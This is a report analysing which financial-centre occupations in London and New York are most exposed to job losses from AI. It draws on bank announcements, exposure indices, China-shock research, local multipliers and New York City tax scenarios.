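More British employers expect to reduce early-career hiring than to increase it. Lizzie Crowley of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, told the London Assembly about a survey of more than 2,000 senior decision-makers. Among organisations that had integrated AI deeply, some had increased early-career recruitment over the past year and others had reduced it. For the next three years, 40% of respondents expected to recruit fewer people at the start of their careers and 27% expected to recruit more. Crowley cautioned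 that these answers measure sentiment, not the number of jobs involved, and that many employers are still experimenting.

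## Which financial-centre occupations are most at risk

Vacancies that fall in a slowdown may come back when the economy picks up. A financial centre is more likely to end up with permanently fewer people in an occupation that meets most of these conditions:

- Many people in the city do the job. Losing 30% of 50,000 clerks costs a city 15,000 jobs, while a specialism with 500 members could vanish almost unnoticed.
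- The job scores high on several indices that use different methods.
- It has few unexposed tasks, or employers can combine those tasks into fewer jobs.
- No law requires a named person to do the work.
- Demand for the work is growing slowly, and clients wouldn't buy much more of it if it were cheaper.
- Employers are already cutting these jobs or leaving them unfilled.

The legal condition protects fewer jobs than it seems to. In the UK, when an accountancy firm audits a company, a named senior auditor has to sign the report. A bank has to appoint an officer who decides whether to report suspected money laundering, and English law reserves some legal work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. But these rules don't set a minimum number of staff to prepare the work.

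Evidence of what employers are doing needs the most sorting, because announcements often combine jobs that have already gone with targets for 2030.

### What banks have cut and what they plan to cut

In May 2026, Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that focuses on Asia, announced that it would cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. Li (2026) reports in the Reuters article *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030* that the bank had about 51,000 support staff. The bank's chief executive, Bill Winters, said automation and AI would drive the reduction. He denied that it was cost-cutting and described it as "replacing in some cases lower-value human capital" with investment. He later apologised for the remark. The bank is also investing in wealth management and corporate banking, according to *Standard Chartered plans 15% cut to corporate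 functions roles* (Human Resources Online, 2026).

The planned cuts are gradual. Fifteen per cent of the bank's 51,000 support roles is 7,650, or about 1,700 a year (3.3%) until the end of 2030. More support staff than that probably leave each year anyway, so the bank might reach its target with few redundancies.

In November, Winters said the bank had automated about 25,000 roles over 11 years and replaced them with other roles, leaving its workforce at about 100,000, according to *渣打CEO回应AI失业潮* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Li gives 80,000, so the two figures probably count staff differently. On Winters's numbers, the bank automated an average of almost 2,300 roles a year, more than it now plans to cut annually. This time, however, it expects its support functions to shrink.

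Many of the affected jobs are outside London, and 凤凰网 reports that the cuts will fall hardest on back-office centres in Chennai, Bangalore, Kuala Lumpur and Warsaw. Yet Standard Chartered, which employs about 22,000 people at its Indian centres, also expects technology roles there to grow, according to Business Standard's *Standard Chartered expects India tech hub roles to grow as AI expands* (2026). Both could happen if the centres lose payment processors and gain engineers. In August, the bank's *Management Team Update* announced that one executive would take charge of payments processing, trade operations and reconciliation, to bring oversight of change closer to the people carrying it out. The release announced no job cuts, but clerks do much of the work in these operations.

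Barclays said in October that its 2026 restructuring would cut about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce. The total includes 1,000 jobs cut in the first half of the year, according to *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026). About 60% of the restructuring concerns support functions, including software developers. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the cuts are worldwide but will affect the UK business most.

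AI probably accounts for only part of the 5,000 job cuts at Barclays. The bank expects the programme to save more than £1.1 billion in 2027, before costs. That is over £220,000 per job, far more than a typical member of support staff costs, so much of the saving must come from elsewhere. The bank's chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake". The union Unite accuses Barclays of using AI as an excuse. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, told Cameron that the announcement shows AI beginning to influence employment decisions in banking, but that it would be wrong to attribute all 5,000 cuts to it.

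HSBC's proposal is the most surprising because it concerns people who deal with clients. *HSBC set to axe UK wealth jobs as AI takes hold* (Norman, 2026) reports that the bank is consulting on changes to its UK wealth business that could halve the number of management and specialist roles and remove up to 70% of financial advisers. The changes could affect hundreds of relationship managers and advisers across the country.

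| Bank | Jobs already cut | Cuts planned or proposed | Where | Stated role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 1,000 in the first half of 2026 | About 4,000 more | Worldwide, with the UK most affected | One part of a wider programme |
| Standard Chartered | No figure given | More than 7,000 roles by 2030 | Hardest in India, Malaysia and Poland | A main driver, with other automation |
| HSBC, UK wealth business | None by early October | Half of management and specialist roles, up to 70% of advisers | Across the UK | Part of a push to cut costs |
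| DBS, Singapore | No figure given | 10% of the workforce over three years, announced in 2025 | No breakdown given | The reason for the cuts |

Other statements are weaker evidence. 凤凰网 also lists Citigroup's plan to cut 20,000 jobs by the end of 2026, but doesn't say how many of the cuts are due to AI. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has said AI will eliminate jobs, and Citigroup's Jane Fraser has said it will make some roles unnecessary, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna varnar*. Neither remark gives a planned number of cuts. Cameron cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that employers had mentioned AI in 21% of job-cut announcements as of September. The firm counts the reasons employers give, which may not be the real ones.

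Surveys find fewer cuts than the announcements suggest. Dwan-O'Reilly reports that about 5% of UK businesses using AI said in March 2026 that it had enabled them to reduce their headcount, while 51% said it had made no net difference. Among larger businesses, 7% reported cuts. In a separate CIPD survey, 17% of employers thought AI would shrink their workforce during 2026, rising to 26% of large private companies. They considered junior managerial, professional and administrative roles most at risk.

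### How the groups compare

The household survey behind the London estimates is too small to count single occupations reliably, so the table gives the nearest available figure, and several groups share the same figure. By the same calculation that gives roughly 50,000 London finance jobs at the ILO's Level 4, another 160,000 or so are at Level 3. The counts for law, consultancy and accountancy cover everyone who works in those industries in the Square Mile, including receptionists. New York's figure of 198,200 securities workers is also an industry total.

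The second index is Microsoft's applicability score, which is based on chatbot use in 2024. Each figure is for the job's wider US occupational group.

| Group | Nearest London count | ILO level | Microsoft score | Hiring or employers' plans | Main barrier to cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, clerks and assistants | 280,000 administrative staff at Level 4, all industries | 4, but 3 for personal assistants | 0.24 for financial clerks | Adverts recovering slowly | Unusual cases and old systems |
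| Payments, claims and client-checking staff | Part of the 50,000 finance jobs at Level 4 | 4 or 3 | 0.24 | Banks cutting support roles | Cost of a missed fraud |
| Customer service staff | Part of the 160,000 finance jobs at Level 3 | 3 | 0.33 | Barclays' call volumes falling | Complaints and distressed customers |
| Analysts and junior bankers | Part of the 160,000 | 3 | 0.23 | London analyst vacancies down by over three quarters since 2022 | Client contact and judgement |
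| Accountants and auditors | 26,000 in accountancy | 3 | 0.23 | Unclear | A named auditor's signature |
| Software developers | Part of the 160,000 | 3 | 0.29 | City vacancies down; Barclays wants fewer | Security and checking |
| Paralegals | Part of 55,000 in law | 1 | None for paralegals | UK vacancies down by over 60% since 2023 | A solicitor's need to check the work |
| Solicitors | Part of 55,000 in law | Limited exposure | 0.17 | Numbers growing, though City vacancies are down | Reserved work and liability |
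| Consultants | 48,000 in management consultancy | 2 | 0.24 | City vacancies down | Winning over the client's managers |
| Compliance and risk staff | No separate count | 2 for regulatory professionals | 0.24 | Unclear | Named officers and regulators |
| Brokers, advisers and relationship managers | Spread across several levels | 4 for brokers, 3 for advisers | 0.23 for advisers | HSBC proposes to cut advisers | Trust and large or unusual trades |

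The Microsoft scores are similar for most of these groups, so a ranking has to depend mainly on the tasks that remain and on what employers are doing.

### Clerks, bookkeepers and processing staff

AI can now read an invoice, match it to a payment, enter it in the accounts and draft a query if the amounts differ. It can also take minutes and arrange meetings. It is less useful when a supplier won't answer, when the only record is in a system it can't access, or when a payment is so unusual that somebody has to decide whether to stop it.

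Every administrative occupation in the London study has some exposure to AI, with 61% of administrative staff at Level 4 and 27% at Level 3. About 280,000 administrative staff are at Level 4, which implies roughly 125,000 at Level 3. Dwan-O'Reilly reports that job advertisements for Level 4 occupations recovered least between early 2025 and early 2026, although trends differed widely between individual occupations at that level.

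The MIT index by Mouchel and colleagues gives office support low scores, which seems to contradict the ILO. The scores are low partly because work that depends on the employer's own databases, such as a bank clerk's, gets at most half credit. Large banks can afford to connect AI to those databases, and once they do, the clerk's real exposure is higher than the index suggests. The ILO's exposure level is probably the better guide here.

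Executive assistants do a wider mix of work than bookkeepers, including judging which callers matter and which meetings can move. But employers can share each assistant among more executives. If software takes over enough diary and travel work for one assistant to support eight executives instead of four, the employer needs half as many assistants.

Processing staff handle payments and insurance claims, or check the identity and ownership of new clients. AI can gather company records, compare names with sanctions lists and write up the file. A person still has to resolve unclear matches, and the bank is liable if it accepts a criminal as a client.

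That barrier slows the cuts but doesn't prevent them. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 alerts a day and AI can safely close 800. If the remaining 200 take twice as long as the average alert did, the team has 40% of its old workload, so the bank needs 60% fewer reviewers. It would need more reviewers than that if the AI raised many false alarms or a regulator asked for a second check.

These jobs also rank near the top of the index of how easily developers could train AI on each task. American Banker reported in July that AI had begun to replace operations analysts (*AI is starting to replace humans in operations analyst jobs*, 2026). Higher demand is unlikely to make up for much of the lost work.

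How many jobs London or New York would lose this way is less certain, because banks moved much of their processing to cheaper places long ago. The clerks who remain in the head-office cities may handle the harder cases or work closely with traders, which would make them more difficult to replace. But they also cost more, so a bank saves more by automating their work.

### Customer service staff

Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure in Anthropic's data. AI can answer routine questions about balances and charges, and it can find the right policy for a human agent while a customer is talking. It is a poorer substitute for a human agent when the customer is bereaved, has been defrauded, or is angry that the automated system has already failed.

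Barclays says better customer-facing technology has reduced call-centre volumes by 10% over the past year, and that its call-centre staff have become more productive. The two effects multiply, so if each agent handled, say, 10% more calls, the bank would need about 18% fewer agents (0.9 ÷ 1.1 = 0.82). Barclays doesn't say how much productivity has risen or how much of the technology is AI.

Mawson reports that the number of employees per branch has also fallen by about 10%. Banks have call centres and branches across the country, so customer service may be among the banking occupations most at risk without accounting for the most job losses in the City.

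### Analysts, junior bankers and accountants

Junior bankers compare companies, update valuation models and build slides for pitches. Equity analysts do similar research for investors. AI can now produce a first version of nearly all of this work, including the spreadsheets. It can't win a client's confidence over several years. Someone also still has to answer for relying on a faulty valuation, but that is usually the senior banker, so this responsibility does little to protect the junior's job.

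Workers also gave AI high marks in MIT FutureTech's tests of text-based tasks, which supports the same conclusion. But in these tests the AI receives a defined task and the information it needs. An analyst often has to discover that the client asked the wrong question, or that last year's figures used a different definition.

Maple warns that seniority may not protect a job, because specialist work such as analysis is increasingly automated too. For now, cuts to junior roles look more likely, because a bank can make them by hiring fewer graduates. The evidence is mixed. London vacancies for financial analysts have fallen sharply since the 2022 boom, but the US payroll data show little link between exposure and junior employment in occupations where most people have degrees.

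Strong demand could also hide the effect of AI for years. If takeovers recovered strongly, banks might hire more junior staff even though they needed fewer for each deal, and then cut deeply in the next slump.

Accountants and tax experts are at Level 3. AI can extract figures from contracts, draft a tax return and test every invoice where a trainee would have tested a sample. It can't count stock in a warehouse, and directors may be less frank with software than with an experienced auditor who asks why they expect a bad debt to be paid.

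Demand for audits is unusually limited. The law requires many companies to have one, but a lower price doesn't lead them to buy a second. Auditors could use the time AI saves to examine more transactions, and regulators might come to expect it. Unless that happens, a firm that needs fewer hours for each audit will need fewer trainees. Demand for tax and business advice could grow more easily, since many small companies buy very little.

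### Software developers

Programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, and Barclays is the clearest example of an employer linking developer cuts to AI. Its finance director, Anna Cross, said the support cuts include "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". The bank didn't publish a number for developers.

AI can write and convert code, write tests and fix simple errors. Dwan-O'Reilly cites experiments in which coding assistants made well-defined or repetitive work at least 25% faster, with the largest gains among less experienced developers. Experienced developers on complex tasks sometimes lost time because they had to correct poor output. Those studies date from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

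A bank still needs people to decide what the software should do, connect it to systems that are decades old, and make sure it doesn't put customers' money at risk. As coding gets faster, these steps become the bottleneck. A bank may therefore want fewer programmers and more security engineers.

Developers have higher usage scores than clerks but rank below them in risk, mainly because of the demand for software. Most banks have long lists of software they would build if it were cheaper, including the connections that AI needs. UK companies working on AI are also adding jobs. They employed more than 86,000 people in 2024, a third more than in 2022, and over half of these companies are registered in London. But people who lose jobs at a bank won't necessarily get the new ones, and the AI companies may also need fewer developers as their own tools improve.

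### Why paralegals score both low and high

Paralegals research the law, organise evidence and draft routine documents for solicitors. In Britain they belong to the legal associate professionals group, which the ILO puts at Level 1, the lowest of its exposed levels. Their score in the MIT index is 0.86, up from 0.53 in the benchmark.

Differences in weighting could explain much of this gap. Suppose a paralegal has ten tasks, and AI can do almost all of two of them, legal research and document drafting, and none of the other eight. The ILO counts tasks equally, so the job averages about 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and this combination of a low average and a high spread puts it in Level 1. If research and drafting take up 70% of the paralegal's week, an index that weights tasks by time gives the same job a score of about 0.7.

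The ILO also rated potential for automation rather than time saved. An AI agent may easily halve the time it takes to search for relevant cases, but a solicitor still has to confirm that the cases exist and support the argument.

The MIT score is probably more useful for predicting the number of paralegals. Law firms can divide the remaining tasks among fewer people, and paralegal vacancies fell by 60% while the number of solicitors grew. Legal secretaries, at Level 3, face similar pressure.

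Solicitors are harder to replace. They negotiate with the other side, advise on risks the client hadn't considered, and accept liability if the advice is wrong. AI also lets them do drafting they used to delegate. That could protect solicitors at the expense of paralegals, and later reduce how many trainees firms need.

### Consultants, compliance and risk staff

Management consultants are at Level 2, but junior consultants can do much of the same work as market research analysts, such as comparing competitors and summarising survey results. Market research analysts' score rises from 0.50 to 0.89 in the MIT index. Interviewing a client's staff and persuading a board to close a division are still mostly human work, and the ILO rates the exposure of consultancy directors as limited.

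Consultancies may gain from AI for a while because clients pay them to introduce it. The recent falls in consulting vacancies and employment are weak evidence of job losses from AI, because clients quickly cut spending on consultants when business is poor.

Compliance staff interpret rules and investigate possible breaches, while risk staff estimate how much a bank could lose. AI can summarise a new regulation, compare it with the bank's policies, search messages for signs of market abuse and draft a report for the regulator. Somebody with authority inside the bank still has to decide whether to report a colleague or tell a profitable trading desk to stop.

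AI also creates work for these departments, since somebody has to check whether a lending model discriminates or an AI agent can move money without approval. These checks are plausibly among the new tasks that offset automation. They may not help everyone, because Standard Chartered's "corporate functions" and Barclays' "support functions" could include routine compliance jobs. People who screen alerts are at much greater risk than those who write the bank's policy on them.

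### Brokers, traders and relationship managers

Brokers are at Level 4 alongside bookkeepers. Although brokers are well paid, much of their work is handling information, such as finding prices, passing on orders and recording deals. Electronic markets have already taken over a lot of simple trading, but an occupation-level score can't show how much. The brokers and traders who remain are more likely to handle large or unusual transactions, where they need to know who might buy without revealing that someone wants to sell.

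HSBC's proposal suggests that client contact does not always protect a job from AI. Norman reports that the division under review serves both private banking clients and those of HSBC Premier, the bank's service for affluent customers. Cameron cites a Bloomberg report that HSBC wants to use AI to serve affluent clients more efficiently. Many of these clients' questions, such as how much to pay into a pension, have fairly standard answers. A family selling a business for £50 million has more complicated needs and can pay for a person's time.

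Racquel Oden, HSBC's US head of wealth, told a conference of advisers in November that AI wouldn't replace them (Rogers, 2026, *AI revolution in full swing, but it won't replace advisors*). Her audience probably wanted to hear that. Her statement is compatible with the British proposal if the bank keeps its advisers but gives each of them many more clients.

### A ranking

The occupational groups are ranked by the likely percentage fall in jobs in London or New York over roughly the next five years, compared with what would have happened without AI. The confidence ratings are judgements about each group's place in the ranking, because the evidence doesn't support precise forecasts.

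| Rank | Group | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bookkeepers, data-entry staff and other finance clerks | High | Few tasks remain, and cheaper work creates little extra demand |
| 2 | Payments, claims and client-checking staff | High for banks, moderate for the cities | Banks are cutting support roles, but many are abroad |
| 3 | Customer service staff | High for banks, moderate for the cities | Calls are falling and each agent can handle more |
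| 4 | Paralegals, legal secretaries and executive assistants | Moderate | Employers can share the remaining work among fewer people |
| 5 | Junior analysts, junior bankers and trainee accountants | Moderate | Employers can cut graduate intakes without redundancies |
| 6 | Advisers and relationship managers for affluent customers | Low | The case depends heavily on one bank's proposal |
| 7 | Software developers | Low | Exposure is very high, but so is potential demand |
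| 8 | Consultants | Low | AI creates projects while reducing the work in each |
| 9 | Compliance and risk specialists | Moderate | Regulation and AI itself create more to check |
| 10 | Solicitors, senior bankers and specialist traders | Moderate | Clients pay for trust, negotiation and responsibility |

Developers are the hardest group to place. If banks soon run out of software worth building, they could move up to fourth.

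Ranking by the number of jobs lost instead of the percentage would also change the order. A 30% fall in London's roughly 50,000 finance jobs at Level 4 would eliminate 15,000 jobs. A 10% fall in the 160,000 at Level 3, which include most of the industry's analysts, accountants and developers, would eliminate 16,000, and those jobs are generally better paid.

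## Financial centres and manufacturing towns compared

A large financial centre could lose more jobs to AI than any factory town lost to imports and still suffer less, because it has so many other jobs. The share of local jobs lost is a simple measure of how concentrated the damage is:

share of local jobs lost = share of local jobs in the affected work × share of those jobs that disappear

If a city has 10% of its jobs in finance and a tenth of those jobs disappear, it loses 1% of all its jobs. If a town has 30% of its jobs in one industry and half of those jobs disappear, it loses 15%.

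This assumes that AI affects only finance. The result changes a lot if AI affects all office jobs and these make up 60% of the city's jobs.

| Place | Affected work, as a share of local jobs | Share of those jobs lost | Share of local jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, finance only | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| City, all office work | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| City, all office work, larger cuts | 60% | 25% | 15% |
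| Factory town | 30% | 50% | 15% |

In the third row, the city loses as large a share of its jobs as the town, although each office worker is half as likely to lose their job as a worker in the town's main industry. The town is vulnerable because it depends on one industry. The city has many industries, but its banks, law firms, consultancies and government departments employ people to do similar work on screens, so they could all shrink at the same time.

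Finance provides 7.2% of London's jobs. If it lost 16.5% of them, as the Tufts model predicts for the American industry, London would lose 1.2% of its jobs. The same calculation gives about 5.5% for the Square Mile, where a third of the jobs are in financial services. But the people who work there live all over London and the commuter belt, so the lost pay would be spread over a much wider area than in a factory town.

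### What imports did to manufacturing areas

The best evidence on concentrated job losses comes from the "China shock", the surge in Chinese exports after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows American workers from 2000 to 2019 using administrative records from 43 states. It divides the country into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. A zone's exposure is the growth in Chinese imports in each industry between 2000 and 2007, weighted by that industry's share of local jobs. A zone that made furniture was therefore much more exposed than one that processed food.

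Imports can also grow because American customers want more of a product. To isolate the effect of China's growing capacity, Autor and colleagues used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to predict the imports that each American zone faced. They also controlled for manufacturing's share of local jobs, so the estimates compare zones with similar shares of manufacturing jobs whose factories made different products.

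The table shows the effect of one standard deviation of extra exposure. The first three rows are in percentage points of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people in work | −1.4 points | About −1 point |

In the OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2026, Barreto and colleagues describe one standard deviation as the difference between an average region and one around the 80th to 90th percentile of import exposure. In the United States, an increase of that size eliminated about one in seven of a region's manufacturing jobs. Using the same approach for nine Western European countries, but counting imports from Central and Eastern Europe as well as China, they found a loss of about one in ten.

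Other jobs eventually made up for these losses in most countries. In Germany, gains elsewhere exceeded the losses from the start, while this took until 2013 in the United States and until 2015 in Western Europe as a whole. Exposed regions in Canada lost only about one manufacturing job in 23, but they had no offsetting gains.

The American loss is equivalent to about 1.9% of the jobs in an average zone in 2000. London's finance industry would have to lose about a quarter of its jobs for an equivalent loss. The hypothetical factory town, with its loss of 15%, is far worse off than a typical exposed area. Such places are easy to miss in averages, because more than 90% of the manufacturing losses came from the most exposed third of the sector, which includes textiles, furniture and electronics.

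Like the payroll comparisons for AI, these estimates miss any effect that was the same everywhere.

### Places recovered before people did

In the American table, exposed zones gained jobs while the share of their people in work fell. Autor and colleagues explain this by population growth. New workers, many of them young, Hispanic or born abroad, entered the local labour market and took jobs outside manufacturing. Meanwhile, existing residents became less likely to take jobs elsewhere.

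People who had worked in the factories in 2000 gained much less from the recovery. By 2010, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure had lowered their employment rate by about one percentage point. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but many of these workers had moved into local industries that pay similar workers less. Low earners were hit hardest. Factory workers in the top third of earnings also lost jobs in the first decade but had almost caught up by 2019.

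This suggests that a bank's analysts would recover better than its clerks, though even the well-paid factory workers needed more than ten years to recover. Factory workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job in another zone, although economists had expected displaced workers to move to places with more jobs.

Few people moved directly from the shrinking industries to the growing ones. According to Barreto and colleagues, net moves from manufacturing into other local industries accounted for only 14% of the fall in American manufacturing jobs, and net moves between regions accounted for 15%. Almost two thirds of the fall came from older workers passing working age and fewer young people starting out in factories. A bank that hired fewer graduates would shrink in much the same way.

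Such a decline does less harm if young people can get good jobs elsewhere, as they did in the American zones. Fewer of them started work in well-paying manufacturing industries, but a similar number found it in well-paying industries outside manufacturing. Young people in a financial centre might have fewer alternatives, because law, consulting and software could be hiring fewer graduates at the same time.

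The jobs that replaced factory work differed between the United States and Western Europe. In exposed American zones, more than half of the gross job gains were in health and education, and much of the rest was in shops and restaurants. In Western Europe, the gains were partly in health and education and partly in business services, including IT, finance and law. Part of Europe's recovery from factory losses therefore depended on the kinds of office work that AI can now do.

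A financial centre could replace all its lost jobs and still be much poorer, so a count of jobs could make its recovery look more complete than it was. Securities workers in New York earn about $500,000 a year on average, so it would take about ten jobs paying $50,000 to replace the pay from one of these jobs. That average includes very large bonuses for a few people, and the gap for a clerk would be far smaller.

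### Digital technology added jobs before generative AI

Barreto and colleagues also studied digital technology and found a more hopeful result. They counted patent applications worldwide for 40 digital technologies between 2012 and 2021 and matched them to industries with similar descriptions. A region is more exposed if more of its jobs are in industries linked to many of these patents.

Between 2012 and 2017, an extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with a rise in employment equal to 0.4% of the working-age population in Europe and the United States, and 2% in Canada. Most of the gains were in business services and non-routine work. Regions where the technologies mainly suited routine manual work tended to lose jobs, except in Germany.

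This is the best historical evidence that technology could help a financial centre, because the gains came in the kind of work these cities specialise in. When software made analysts and accountants more productive, employers seem to have wanted more of them.

The evidence is much less useful for predicting the effect of AI agents. The employment figures end in 2017, before software could draft a contract or update a valuation model on request. Barreto and colleagues say their analysis doesn't capture recent AI, which may replace and assist workers in different proportions, especially in regions that specialise in IT and finance. The analysis also has no UK data, so it doesn't cover London.

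Patents don't show whether firms adopted the technology. The study controlled for earlier changes in employment, but cities with many digital industries may also have grown for other reasons, such as better universities.

Results for industrial robots were less encouraging. Barreto and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that American areas with more robots had lower employment and wages, with few new service jobs to compensate. In Germany, growth in services made up for the factory jobs lost to robots. If AI agents do whole jobs as robots do, the robot studies may be a better guide to their effects than the evidence from digital patents.

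### Jobs that depend on other jobs

A bank's staff buy lunches, haircuts and childcare, so when the bank cuts jobs, other local people can lose theirs too. The local multiplier is the number of other local jobs that depend on one job in an industry that sells outside the area. Finance in London or New York sells outside the area, though a branch that serves the neighbourhood doesn't.

Estimates of the multiplier vary widely. What Works Growth's *Local multipliers* (2019), a review of published studies, puts the average at 0.9 jobs in local services for each job in a trading industry, and 2.5 for each high-skilled job. Van Dijk's *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (2017) estimates 1.6 to 1.7 on average and 2.0 to 2.3 for high-wage jobs, but finds no significant effect for low-wage jobs.

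More recent work gives lower numbers. Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, tested how earlier results depended on choices such as the years and cities included. They estimate that each job in a trading industry creates half an additional local job, and each high-tech job creates less than one. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, estimate that the original job and the jobs it creates total closer to 1.5 than 2.0, which also implies about half an additional job.

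If London lost 10,000 finance jobs that serve clients elsewhere, a multiplier of 0.5 would mean losing another 5,000 local jobs. A multiplier of 0.9 would mean another 9,000, and one of 2.5 would mean another 25,000.

The higher estimates are more plausible for a financial centre than for most places, because Osman and Kemeny find larger multipliers in better-paid industries and bigger cities. They also find that manufacturing's multiplier is no higher than average, so losing a factory job doesn't hurt other local employers more than losing an average job. But if banks cut clerks first, the knock-on losses could be small at first, then would grow if the cuts reached analysts and bankers.

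Even with the highest of these estimates, the first invented city loses a smaller share of its jobs than the town. A multiplier of 2.5 raises the city's loss from 1% of jobs to 3.5%, while a multiplier of only 0.5 raises the town's from 15% to 22.5%. The China shock results already include these knock-on effects because they count every job in the region, so applying a multiplier to them would count some losses twice.

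Planners often use a different kind of multiplier, calculated from tables of what each industry buys from the others. These tables leave out changes in local wages and prices. When a bank cuts jobs, rents may fall and other firms may find it easier to recruit, so some of them expand. What Works Growth found that, for jobs in other trading industries, the official British tables gave an average multiplier of 0.73, while studies of what actually happened gave 0.4.

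Most of these studies describe what happens when an industry adds jobs, and cuts caused by AI could have different effects. A factory that closes stops buying from its suppliers and leaves an empty building. A bank that automates its reconciliations still has its clients, its offices and most of its suppliers, so the local damage per job lost might be smaller. However, the saved wages may go to shareholders and AI companies elsewhere, so local shops would lose that spending as they would if the bank had closed.

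### Offices, commuters and taxes

Manhattan's office market has shown no sign of a slump so far. The New York City Comptroller's *AI and New York City’s Fiscal Future* (2026) reports that new leasing rose by about a third in 2025, to almost 31 million square feet, and sped up again in early 2026. Rents in the first quarter averaged $82.77 per square foot, 19.5% higher than a year earlier, according to CRE Daily's *New York’s AI Reckoning Hits the Office Market* (2026). Some of the new tenants are AI companies.

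Strong leasing suggests that large employers don't expect to empty their offices soon. It is weaker evidence about jobs in five years, because firms sign long leases and may be moving from older buildings to better ones. If banks later cut jobs and needed less space, landlords would lose income as leases expired, which could be years after the cuts.

A large part of the lost pay would fall outside the city, because almost a third of New York's securities workers live elsewhere: 17% in New Jersey, 7% on Long Island, and 4% each in Westchester County and Connecticut (Newsday, 2025). The cafés and shops near their offices would still lose business. If 10,000 fewer commuters came in three days a week for 48 weeks a year, and each would have spent $20 a day, these businesses would lose about $29 million annually. That is a tiny sum for New York, but the loss would be concentrated on a few streets.

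Tax revenue is a bigger problem. WSHU reports that the securities industry accounted for $6.7 billion in city taxes and $22 billion in state income tax in the last fiscal year. The industry employs about 5% of private-sector workers but provides roughly 8% of the city's tax revenue, which the city expects to total about $84 billion in the 2026 fiscal year.

To see how AI could affect the city's budget, the comptroller's office adapted four national scenarios from Moody's Analytics and added a harsher one of its own. The table compares each scenario with the baseline. The tax figures are cumulative up to the 2030 fiscal year and cover only the taxes that depend most on the economy.

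| Scenario | Probability | Private-sector jobs | Office jobs at the end of 2030 | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy | 35% | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| AI Falls Flat | 25% | 135,000 fewer at the lowest point | 12,000 fewer | $9 billion less |
| Job Replacement | 20% | 96,000 fewer by 2030 | 30,500 fewer | $5.5 billion less |
| Productivity Boon | 15% | 28,000 more by 2030 | No difference | $8 billion more |
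| AI Shockwave | 5% | 259,000 fewer at the lowest point | 145,000 fewer | $14 billion less |

The city loses more tax revenue if AI disappoints investors than if it replaces workers at the pace of the third scenario, because share prices and Wall Street's profits would then fall. In the third scenario, those profits stay above the baseline, which partly offsets the income tax lost from displaced workers. A factory town has no similar offset when its factory closes.

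The Shockwave scenario resembles the invented city where AI affects all office work. The shortfall of 259,000 jobs is about 6% of the city's private-sector employment, close to the 7% in the Tufts forecast and about three times the China shock's effect on a typical exposed zone. But much of the shortfall is growth that never happens, and private-sector employment falls by about 123,000, or a little under 3%, in the two worst years.

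The probabilities are forecasters' judgements from May 2026. The comptroller's office raised its estimate of the chance of a Shockwave to 5% because AI investment and use were growing quickly. Anyone who thinks AI agents will soon do most office tasks would put it much higher.

In past downturns, the city's tax revenue fell below trend by a cumulative 16% of one year's revenue before it recovered. The same shortfall today would be about $13.5 billion, almost the same as in the Shockwave scenario. The city's main reserves of $7.2 billion would cover about half of it. In Britain, the same taxes mostly go to the Treasury, so the whole country would share the loss of tax revenue from London's banks.

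### Savings, skills and the next job

Whether a lost job ruins someone's finances depends partly on how quickly they can find another. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimate this for 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of the US workforce. Their index of adaptive capacity combines four measures:

- Savings: the typical worker's wealth, after subtracting unsecured debt and leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses.
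- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- Local density: how many jobs per square mile there are in the places where people in the occupation tend to work.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Adaptive capacity is the equally weighted average of the four measures, put on a common scale, and occupations are ranked by it. A score of 75 means that the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75% of US workers. Exposure is measured with the 2023 scores, with half credit for tasks that need extra software.

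Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. Most of these workers do clerical or administrative work, and about 86% are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, the Brookings version of the research by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026).

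| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 |
| Information security analysts | 54% | 97 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 30 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 |
| Payroll clerks | 50% | 15 |
| Secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices | 59% | 14 |

An investment analyst, an office clerk and a payroll clerk all have an exposure score of 50%, but their prospects after losing a job are very different. Accountants and financial advisers, though well paid, score only moderately on these prospects compared with other highly exposed occupations, because their skills are more specialised or they tend to be older.

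The most vulnerable workers hold 3.9% of jobs in the average metropolitan area, and the share is between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine areas out of ten. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many administrators. Big cities have lower shares but more of these workers in total.

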